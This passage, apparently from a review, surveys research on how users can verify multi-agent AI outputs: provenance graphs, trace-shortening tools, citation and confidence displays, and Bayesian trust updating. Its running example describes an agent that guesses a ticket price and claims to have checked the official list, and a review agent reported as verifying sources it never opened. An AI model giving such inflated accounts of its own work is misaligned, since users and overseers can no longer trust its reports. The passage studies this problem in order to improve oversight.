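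When the fourth agent was always right, four of the six models checked their teammates about 60% to 85% less with memory of earlier games than without it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. When the fourth agent made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at it, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the whole team. Two mistakes close together generally led to more lasting suspicion than two far apart.

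Checking less was often sensible in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept making almost six checks per game and did worst in every scenario that included mistakes, mainly because its agents waited too long. The payoffs were artificial, and the models were older than today's best. But the results give users a reason to look in the log for the check, since "Verified by the review agent" means little if that agent never opened the source.

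A second AI can also advise the user directly, but experiments on this have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters used different kinds of AI help to label items. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgments along with its confidence or reasoning did significantly worse than people with no help, but people who saw evidence or reasoning without a judgment did not. A user may therefore do better to ask a checking agent for the relevant passages and read them before asking for its verdict.

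Showing people an AI's top two answers is not enough either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing its top two answers helped people when its preferred answer was right, but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. The researchers did not find this imbalance when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

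*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared explanations of a single AI suggestion with explanations that contrasted it with an alternative. People accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with both. The researchers suspected this was because the alternative was even worse whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong. An opposing agent that argues for another wrong answer, such as $35 for a ticket that costs $25, does not help a user find the right one.

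None of these three experiments tested a debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and respond to each other, so they cannot show whether a debate would help a non-expert judge.

### Records that make the work checkable

Tracing is possible only if the system keeps the right records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on provenance, the recorded links between an agent's output and the steps and sources behind it. The review distinguishes between what happened during a run, what influenced the result, and what evidence supports it.

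In the $30 example, the search agent's guess influenced the final answer, so a complete record would link the two. But no source supports the guess. A display that uses the same kind of line for "came from" and "supported by" would make the $30 look well sourced.

The simplest useful record labels each claim with the agent that first stated it and the source it relied on. For the child price, the label would be "search agent, no source", and the user would know to check that price. The system should also store each handoff with everything the receiving agent saw, so that the user could find where "about $30" became "30". When agents disagree, the report should show the conflicting answers, not only the one the lead agent chose.

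A claim-to-evidence graph combines many of these links. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that records a coding agent's session and links the agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. The links have labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reader can follow them back from a claim and open the original records.

The researchers demonstrated the tool on two sessions. In one, an agent added a route-finding function to an existing program. The agent's final status reported one passing test run, but the graph showed what each test covered and that the agent had tested the main behaviour before adding a test for missing locations.

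*LEDGER* copies the original records automatically, but a model decides how to group and link them and can make mistakes. In the museum example, it might link the $30 to the ticket page only because the agent had that page open. *LEDGER* therefore describes the graph as an aid to auditing and keeps the original records visible beside it.

User testing of these records is limited:

| Record | What the user can do with it | Evidence from users |
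|---|---|---|
| Claim labelled with its agent and source | See who first stated the claim and open its source | The experiment with the fictional AI Theta tested source links, but not agent labels |
| Stored handoffs | Find where the wording changed | None from the attribution studies, which tested AI models as readers |
| Visible disagreement | Choose which claims to check first | Tsuchiya and Baba found that one dissenting AI helped, but wide disagreement confused people |
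| Claim-to-evidence graph | Follow a claim back to the original records | None in *LEDGER*, which presents two worked examples |

Both *LEDGER* examples followed a single coding session, so they also don't show how well the graph would work for a team of agents. (The later section on checking during the work covers a study of CoSLR, a multi-agent review tool.) Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance, and that few systems are reported to protect their records against tampering.

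If a product shows none of these records, the user can ask for a table that lists each important claim, the agent that supplied it, the exact source passage and the page's address. A model will write that table, so it may contain the same mistakes as the report. But she can open the addresses and search for the passages, and if the source cell beside the child price were empty, she could start by checking that price.

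## What a check should do to trust, and what it does

When a claim passes a check, the user has a reason to trust it more, but how much more depends on how good the check was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, gives the right amount. In experiments, people often adjust their trust too much or too little, and sometimes they adjust it without changing what they do.

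### How much one result should count

Suppose 10 of the 100 claims in an agent's report are wrong, and the user compares every claim with its source. Her detection rate is 0.6, so she finds six of the ten errors, and she never rejects a correct claim. The other four errors pass, as do the 90 correct claims, so 4 of the 94 claims that pass are wrong. Passing the check therefore lowers a claim's chance of being wrong from 10% to 4.3%.

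If she only skims each source, her detection rate might be 20%. She then finds two of the ten errors, and 8 of the 98 claims that pass are wrong. She has learned little, because the error rate among the claims she accepts has only fallen from 10% to 8.2%. A detection rate this low is realistic, since the experiment with the fictional AI Theta gave a rough estimate of 17%.

In general, if a claim has a chance p of being wrong and passes a check with detection rate d, the chance that it is still wrong is

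p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Detection rate | Claim that starts with a 10% chance of error | Claim that starts with a 40% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she never opens the source) | 10% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 21.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 6.3% |

How much to trust a claim that passes a check depends as much on how likely it was to be wrong beforehand as on the check itself. A shaky claim that passes a fairly good check still has a 21.1% chance of being wrong, twice that of an ordinary claim nobody has checked.

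False alarms weaken the evidence from a failed check. Suppose the user with a detection rate of 0.6 also rejects 10% of the correct claims. Of 100 claims, 15 now fail, 9 of them correct and 6 wrong, so a failed check raises the chance that a claim is wrong from 10% to only 40%.

A second check helps only if it can reveal errors the first one missed. If it has the same detection rate and misses errors independently of the first, it lowers the chance of error from 4.3% to 1.7%. If she rereads the same passage, she will probably miss the same errors, so she would do better to look in the log or find another source.

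### What one result says about the rest of the report

Checking one claim in a report helps a reader judge the rest only when errors cluster, so that some reports are much worse than others. If every report had the same share of wrong claims, and the errors fell at random, the reader would learn nothing about the other claims by checking one.

Suppose four in five reports are good, with 5% of their claims wrong, and one in five is bad, with 30% wrong. The average error rate is then 10%. A user picks one claim at random from a report and checks it carefully enough to notice any error.

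| Result of the check | Chance that the report is bad | Chance that any other claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 20% | 10% |
| The claim is right | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| The claim is wrong | 60% | 20% |

Finding one error doubles her estimate for the rest of the report, while one passed check lowers it by about a percentage point. A pass lowers it so little because even a bad report would pass a given check 70% of the time.

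Unsupported claims seem to cluster somewhat. In Google's AI Overviews, 11% of claims were unsupported. If these had been spread at random, about 75% of Overviews with the typical 12 claims would have contained at least one. The actual share was 58%, although differences in length between Overviews explain part of the gap.

The user can often judge the agent's other claims better by asking what caused the result of a check. If the museum's adult price was wrong because it came from last year's price list, she should doubt every price the agent took from that list, but she has little new reason to doubt opening hours from another page. In the original example, the correct adult price is no evidence for the child price, because the agent copied the first and guessed the second.

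### Citations that nobody opens

A user cannot catch any errors with a citation she never opens. Its presence should raise her trust only if answers with citations are right more often than answers without them.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much citations raise trust. In March 2024, 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot that used ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. For some participants, the software cited relevant pages that it found on Google after the answer was written, so the answer was not based on them. For others, it cited pages at random from earlier participants' questions.

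Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance. In one statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and random citations lowered it by about 0.27 points compared with relevant ones. Participants therefore still trusted answers with random citations slightly more than answers with none.

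Ding and colleagues counted participants as checking a citation when they hovered over its number, which showed the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and they tended to trust those answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or doubt may have led them to check. The researchers favour the second explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

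One result supports them. After a check, trust ratings on later questions did not fall significantly, even when the check had revealed a random link. This suggests checking did not damage people's trust in the chatbot as a whole, but a random link could still have lowered the rating of the answer that contained it. Sceptical people may also check more and give lower ratings. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to decide at random who checks, and ask for a rating before and after the check.

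Clicking isn't a reliable sign of doubt either. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that people who trusted AI search results more also clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Their experiment showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented links raised them as much as valid ones did.

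Ding and colleagues did find a difference between relevant and random links. Their random links came from other people's questions, so anyone who hovered over one might see an address that looked out of place, whereas an invented reference can look exactly like what the reader expects. In both experiments, though, many people treated evidence as if it had been checked just because it was there.

### Whether people learn from results

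A user who works with the same agent repeatedly can also learn how often it is right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use a version of Bayes' rule for this. If she starts with an expected accuracy b, and her experience so far is worth S past results, then after c correct answers and f wrong ones she should expect an accuracy of

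(S × b + c) / (S + c + f)

If she expects 80% of answers to be correct and her experience counts as ten results, one wrong answer should lower her expectation to 73%, and one correct answer should raise it to 82%. If a newcomer's expectation counts as only two results, one wrong answer should lower it from 80% to 53%.

Biswas and colleagues compared this rule with the behaviour of 240 American adults, who used a simulated AI for three tasks. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, saw whether it was right, and estimated its chance of being right next time. On average, they moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required.

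That average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after a result. Among those that did, the change was close to what the rule required. The researchers selected these cases because the estimates had changed, so the finding doesn't show that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to enter a new number.

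Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as a mistake, which seems too strict, because a user with no other information could reasonably expect the same AI to perform somewhat similarly on a new task. But the carry-over would have misled someone who moved from the image task to the grammar task, just as finding a few opening hours correct could mislead a user about an agent's price comparisons.

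All these participants saw the correct answer after every trial, which users of real agents rarely do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without that feedback. Undergraduates answered 30 hard questions, mostly on physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, an older model. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it persuaded participants on the fifth question.

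| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

People learned from the assistant's record only when they saw the correct answers. Even then, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded most of them on the fifth question. They had felt unsure about that question, which made them easier to persuade.

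The two columns come from separate experiments, with 123 and 128 participants. In a third experiment, with 420, the researchers randomly chose who saw the correct answers. This time, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among people who discussed the questions and saw the correct answers, 67% gave up their correct answer when the assistant had a perfect record, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Among those who discussed the questions but didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

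Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, so the study doesn't test checking. But it does show why checks matter to a user who never sees the correct answer, since they are her only feedback on the agent. Weak checks make the agent look more accurate than it is. If checks catch 20% of errors (a detection rate of 0.2) and raise no false alarms, an agent that is wrong half the time will pass 90% of them. A user who mistakes the pass rate for the agent's accuracy would believe it is right 90% of the time. She can correct for this by dividing the share of failed checks by the detection rate. Here, 10% divided by 0.2 gives an error rate of 50%.

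Some users react strongly to the errors they do notice. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31% said that encountering false statements from ChatGPT had significantly reduced their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 49% reported no change. Some were reacting to a single example in the survey itself, including one who wrote, "Let's see if I'll stop using ChatGPT altogether."

A large drop in trust can be reasonable for a newcomer, as the 53% above shows. But a user who abandons an agent after one error, despite a long record of good results, is ignoring most of her evidence. She may also lose the agent's help with tasks it does well, such as the arithmetic in the museum example. Unchanged trust can also be reasonable, because someone who expected an occasional error has little reason to change her mind when she sees one.

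### Doubt that changes no action

A display can make people more sceptical without changing what they do with an answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for a tool that compares a language model's answers with research papers, claim by claim.

The tool first uses a language model to split each paper into short claims, and finds the sentences in the paper most similar to each one. When the user asks a question, one model writes the answer and another splits it into claims. The tool then selects the paper claims relevant to the question and pairs them with answer claims that mean the same thing. The user can click a claim in the answer to see its match. Teal cards show the relevant paper claims that the answer includes, and a bar shows the proportion included. Red cards show the relevant claims that the answer leaves out, which an ordinary citation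 cannot show.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface that linked sentences in the model's answers to passages in the papers.

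| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell moderately (effect size d = 0.44, p = 0.015), but participants did not edit the text any more than before (p = 0.313). With ordinary links, participants who trusted the model more also kept more of its text, but with PaperTrail this relationship disappeared.

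Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations. Learning a complicated interface may have used up effort people would otherwise have put into editing. The tool's openness may have made the system as a whole seem trustworthy, offsetting people's doubts about the model. Or the tool may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so their changes in behaviour cancelled out.

Participants' comments fit the first explanation best. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of participants mentioned lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The researchers add that nobody told participants whether their edits had improved the text, so they could not learn when to act on their doubts.

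The editing measure is also crude because it counts changed words. Correcting one false number barely changes the score, while rewriting a sound paragraph for style looks like a large drop in reliance. The study therefore can't show whether people corrected more errors with PaperTrail. It also can't show whether their lower trust was better calibrated, because the researchers didn't compare trust with how often the model was right. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest change in editing.

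These participants were experts in research, although the researchers excluded anyone who knew the four papers well. Non-experts would probably find the cards harder to judge and might react differently. Evidence displays can also raise people's confidence, and taking part in each step of the work can raise their trust (see the next two sections).

Participants' opinions and actions also differed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants who never saw the correct answers rated the always-wrong assistant higher than the always-right one for how often it said incorrect things (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 7), but both assistants persuaded them equally often.

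How people verify may also affect their trust. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) reports an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who verified an agent's output through its own explanation reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked information sources. They also found the process more seamless.

This is not a reason to prefer explanations. If the agent's answers were correct, people who confirmed them in a source were right to trust them more. If people chose how to verify, the more doubtful people may have chosen explanations. The result contrasts with the Theta experiment, in which explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Reading an explanation to find fault with it may have a different effect from just seeing one beside the answer.

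### Giving up "I don't know"

When a check is inconclusive, it is often best to withhold judgement. For example, a family that cannot find the child price can leave the exact saving out of its budget. Film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that access to an AI's answer makes people much less willing to withhold judgement. The experiments involved 3,132 people in total and an AI that was almost always wrong.

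The table shows how often participants declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | No AI | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |

People with access to the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones. Without money at stake, 9.2% of their responses were correct, compared with 27.5% for people without the AI. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as being used where people would otherwise have given none. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

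When participants could gain or lose 10 cents on each answer, they could expect to gain by answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. In the fourth experiment, people who saw the AI's advice declined to answer 7% of the time and were correct 14% of the time. People without the AI declined 39% of the time and were correct 27% of the time. At those rates, over six questions, people with the AI's advice would lose about 39 cents and people without it about 4 cents.

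People would be sensible to say "I don't know" less often when they use an AI that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people reduce it to the same degree with such an AI. They also did not record whether anyone looked for the answers elsewhere, so the experiments can't show whether checking would have made people more willing to withhold judgement.

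## Displays that help a user find the error

A user who wants to check an agent's work often has to choose between a log that is too long to read and a summary that may leave out the mistake. Researchers have tested several displays meant to solve this problem. The main ones let people check faster and made them more confident, but did little to help them catch more errors.

### Long logs and short summaries

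For *HANSEL*, Zhang and colleagues went through the logs of 96 web tasks and marked the steps that a person would need to trace or verify the answer. Only 297 of the 1,177 steps, about a quarter, qualified. In the rest, the agent was loading homepages, scrolling, retrying failed actions or following searches that it later abandoned. The marking took about 20 hours, roughly 12 minutes per run, so it was slow even for people who knew what to look for.

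A summary saves this time by leaving steps out. In the museum example, it might read "Looked up ticket and pass prices, then calculated the saving." The agent did both, but the reader can't tell that it never found one of the prices.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, every action with the agent's reason for it, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots.

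In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might at work. They and the agent failed one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question. In the failed pizza order, described earlier, the log listed three items when the cart held two.

The agent estimated the youth price in six aquarium attempts. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them worked out the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

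Participants found the display wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the details only if something in it seemed wrong. This strategy fails when the error is believable, such as a $30 child's ticket.

### Steps, citations or requirements

In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter displays, which they made by hand from real runs. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short text explaining the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants used each display to judge three answers, two of which were wrong, and could always open the full log.

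| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is tentative. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own tasks, so the list may have done best only because its errors were easier to spot. People also spent longest on the list and went back to the full log most often while using it, which may have helped them.

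Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. When people accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

### Why a reasonable process persuades

Sensible steps are evidence for an answer only if right answers come with them more often than wrong answers do. In the museum example, a flowchart would show the agent opening the ticket page, opening the membership page and calculating the saving. It would look the same whether the agent had found the $25 price or guessed $30. A reader who asks "Is this what I would have done?" would say yes in both cases, because the mistake was that the agent failed to find the price at one step.

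People are also poor at noticing that something is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI explanation each, justifying a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers planted flaws in some of the explanations. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that skipped an important step. They also reported an error in 16% of explanations that had none.

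Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but did not change how much they said they trusted the AI. The exact rates may not apply to agents' logs, because moral judgements are harder to settle than ticket prices and participants only had to say whether there was an error, not locate it. However, a missing price is the kind of flaw that participants noticed least.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people who can't verify an answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates AI answers to hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The table shows how often participants accepted the answers. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

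| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That seems too harsh a judgment of the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. People who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against. But the full reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers. Seeing arguments for and against may have helped, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a six-point difference could be due to chance.

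Even brief reasoning from an AI can persuade people to agree with it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

### Listing requirements and assumptions

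A list of requirements and assumptions shows the reader what the answer depends on. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, and the system can write it down before the agent starts. An assumption is a choice the agent made because the user had not specified something. The final version of the Microsoft display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, so the reader could distinguish a fact the agent never found from one that counted against the answer.

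For the museum question, the requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Price for an adult | Found: $40 | Ticket page |
| Price for a two-year-old | Found: free | Ticket page |
| Price for a five-year-old | **Not found** | The agent did not open the "Other tickets" tab |
| Price of the family pass | Found: $280 | Membership page |
| Terms of the pass | **Not checked** | The agent did not open the linked page |
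| Saving over four visits | **Uncertain**: $160 | The calculation uses a guessed price |

The assumptions would be:

- A five-year-old's ticket costs $30. Every dollar of error here changes the saving by $4.
- The pass covers both adults and both children.
- The family will bring no guests.
- Tickets cost the same on all four days, and the pass is valid on each of them.

The user can now go straight to the closed tab, but only because the list gives each price its own line. A single line that read "Ticket prices: found" would hide the problem, just as the summary did.

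Many of an agent's assumptions concern the user's own circumstances, so she can judge them without expertise. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum lived in Washington state, but that visitors to the Seattle Aquarium did not. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required residents to tick a box. In both cases the agent made the assumption that took the least work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking the user about every such choice during the run would burden her too much (the next section covers approval during the work).

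The third Microsoft study tested the list as part of a complete interface. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant part of the log and to a highlighted screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary display for four and the new one for the other four, with about five minutes per answer.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. They counted 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

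| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The 95% confidence intervals for speed and accuracy both include zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. (A later section discusses whether such small samples can show an effect.)

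The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary display. People who missed an error with the new display were more sure of their judgement.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this. They had prepared the lists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. In the museum example, the child price could get a check mark because the agent claimed that it "checked the official price list". The check mark would make the overclaim more convincing. It would be safer to mark an item as found only when a tool's result contains it, and to show the passage.

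Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. But the study may underestimate the list's value in everyday use, because participants could browse the web freely and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays.

### Reopening the page as the agent saw it

*HANSEL* shortens the log to the web pages that the answer depends on, and lets the user work with those pages directly. It does this in four steps:

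1. It divides the log into pages by grouping consecutive steps at the same web address.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the question, the agent's answer and the log. It picks out the pages that led to the answer and copies the exact text or settings that matter. Its instructions are to leave out abandoned searches, blocked pages and repeated information.
3. HANSEL opens those pages in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's typing, clicks, filters and scrolling.
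4. It highlights the relevant text and settings in red.

In one task, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in nearby Highland Park. HANSEL showed the search page with the wrong location highlighted and the student filter and sorting by price still applied. The user could correct the location there and see the new result without setting up the search again.

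HANSEL reduced the average run from 5.2 pages to 2.4. By the researchers' own marking, 80% of the pages it chose were relevant, but it left out 14% of the relevant pages, so a user can't assume that it shows every relevant page.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people recruited from a university. Each did eight tasks (112 trials in total), alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary display with the agent's answer and source links. Both displays included the full log. The agent's answer was wrong in half the tasks, and participants had to submit the correct answer, so noticing an error was not enough.

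| Measure | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct submission | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| All correct submissions | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). With source links, people often switched between the agent's answer and a separate browser, and some repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. With HANSEL, they completed half of their correct submissions without leaving the program.

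The difference in accuracy is much less certain (p = .29). When the agent was wrong, people submitted 19 correct answers out of 28 instead of 17. Their confidence rose by more than a point, yet they still failed to correct about a third of the wrong answers. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether it had done them correctly. A shorter set of pages can therefore persuade people by showing them a reasonable process, as a flowchart does.

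An empty HANSEL display could also warn the user. In one of the logs, the agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia. It wrote that it was answering from its own knowledge, and it did not base the answer on any page. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to display, and a user could notice that without any expertise.

In the museum example, HANSEL would probably open the ticket page with the "Other tickets" tab still closed. Because the page is live, the user could click the tab and find the child price. But if the museum has raised its prices since the agent visited the page, the user will see the new price and may wrongly conclude that the agent misread the old one. A saved screenshot next to the live page would let her see both prices.

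### Putting the passage beside the claim

The best evidence on how to display sources comes from a larger experiment, in which Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to find errors in a dataset that an AI had compiled from three articles about protecting endangered animals. Each person judged 15 entries, such as a study's location or main finding. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the entries with plausible errors.

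One group could open the full article. A second group saw the three passages whose wording best matched each entry. A third saw an explanation from another AI that the researchers had asked to justify the entry. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on the published averages.

| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Entries accepted | Errors noticed | Correct entries rejected |
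|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 86%, 83% and 81%, but the groups differed greatly in the errors they caught. Most entries were correct, so people with the AI explanation could do well overall by accepting nearly everything. They also trusted the AI that had compiled the dataset more than the other groups did.

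The passages shortened a check by more than a quarter without lowering the detection rate. The AI explanation made checks faster still but halved the detection rate. To apply the earlier decision rule, suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $200. Using the explanation instead of the passages would save about eight seconds, worth six cents at $30 an hour, but would reduce the value of the check by about $8.

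These detection rates are probably higher than most users would achieve with an agent's report. Some of the errors were obvious, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada, and every participant knew to look for mistakes.

Passages also worked less well when an entry was a list or a summary. People who saw only passages accepted fewer of these entries than people who had the full article, and they seemed slightly less accurate, although that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected entries when the passages did not contain enough to confirm them. A display should therefore show the passage first and keep the full document one click away. This would also let people check in their own way, which the fixed cards in PaperTrail made harder.

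### Colours and confidence labels

A display can also use colour to show which quotations need attention. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a writing assistant that quotes from a collection of documents about climate storytelling. The software searches the documents for each quotation and underlines it in green for a close match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opens the document at the matching passage.

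The software marked 84 of 1,340 quotations in yellow or red, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of these were wrong. The AI had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The researchers did not report a similar check of the green quotations, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

The researchers compared this display with ordinary numbered citations in a study of 26 creative professionals. Participants hovered over citations and quotations an average of 21.35 times with the colours and 3.46 times without them. However, 95% of the hovers with the colours were on the coloured underlines, which the ordinary display did not have, so the difference does not show a sixfold increase in checking. Participants opened source documents an average of 2.58 times with the colours and 1.77 times without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

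The underline colours directed people's attention. Each yellow or red underline got 3.24 hovers on average, compared with 0.86 for each green one, among participants who hovered over both kinds. Trust also rose, from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. The study did not measure whether people removed the bad quotations, so it can't show whether the higher trust was justified.

A green underline shows only that the words appear in the source, not that they support the claim beside them. In the museum example, "Adults $40" would be green, but the $30 child price would have no colour unless the agent presented it as a quotation.

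Many people also want to know how confident the AI is, but a confidence label is harder to interpret than a text match. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about such labels. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the AI had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

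The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources with confident or cautious wording, or no indicator. People rated answers marked high-confidence as slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). The researchers assigned the confidence levels to right and wrong answers alike, so this difference did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

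The indicators stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right. This is expected, since the indicator then added no information, but it doesn't help a user who never learns the correct answer. People lost the most trust when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. The experiment did not test an indicator that matched the AI's real accuracy, which might be more useful.

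In the interviews, participants preferred excerpts from sources to bare links because they could see which part of the answer came from where.

### Which features to build

The table grades each feature by how well these studies support it as a way to help people find errors.

| Feature | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
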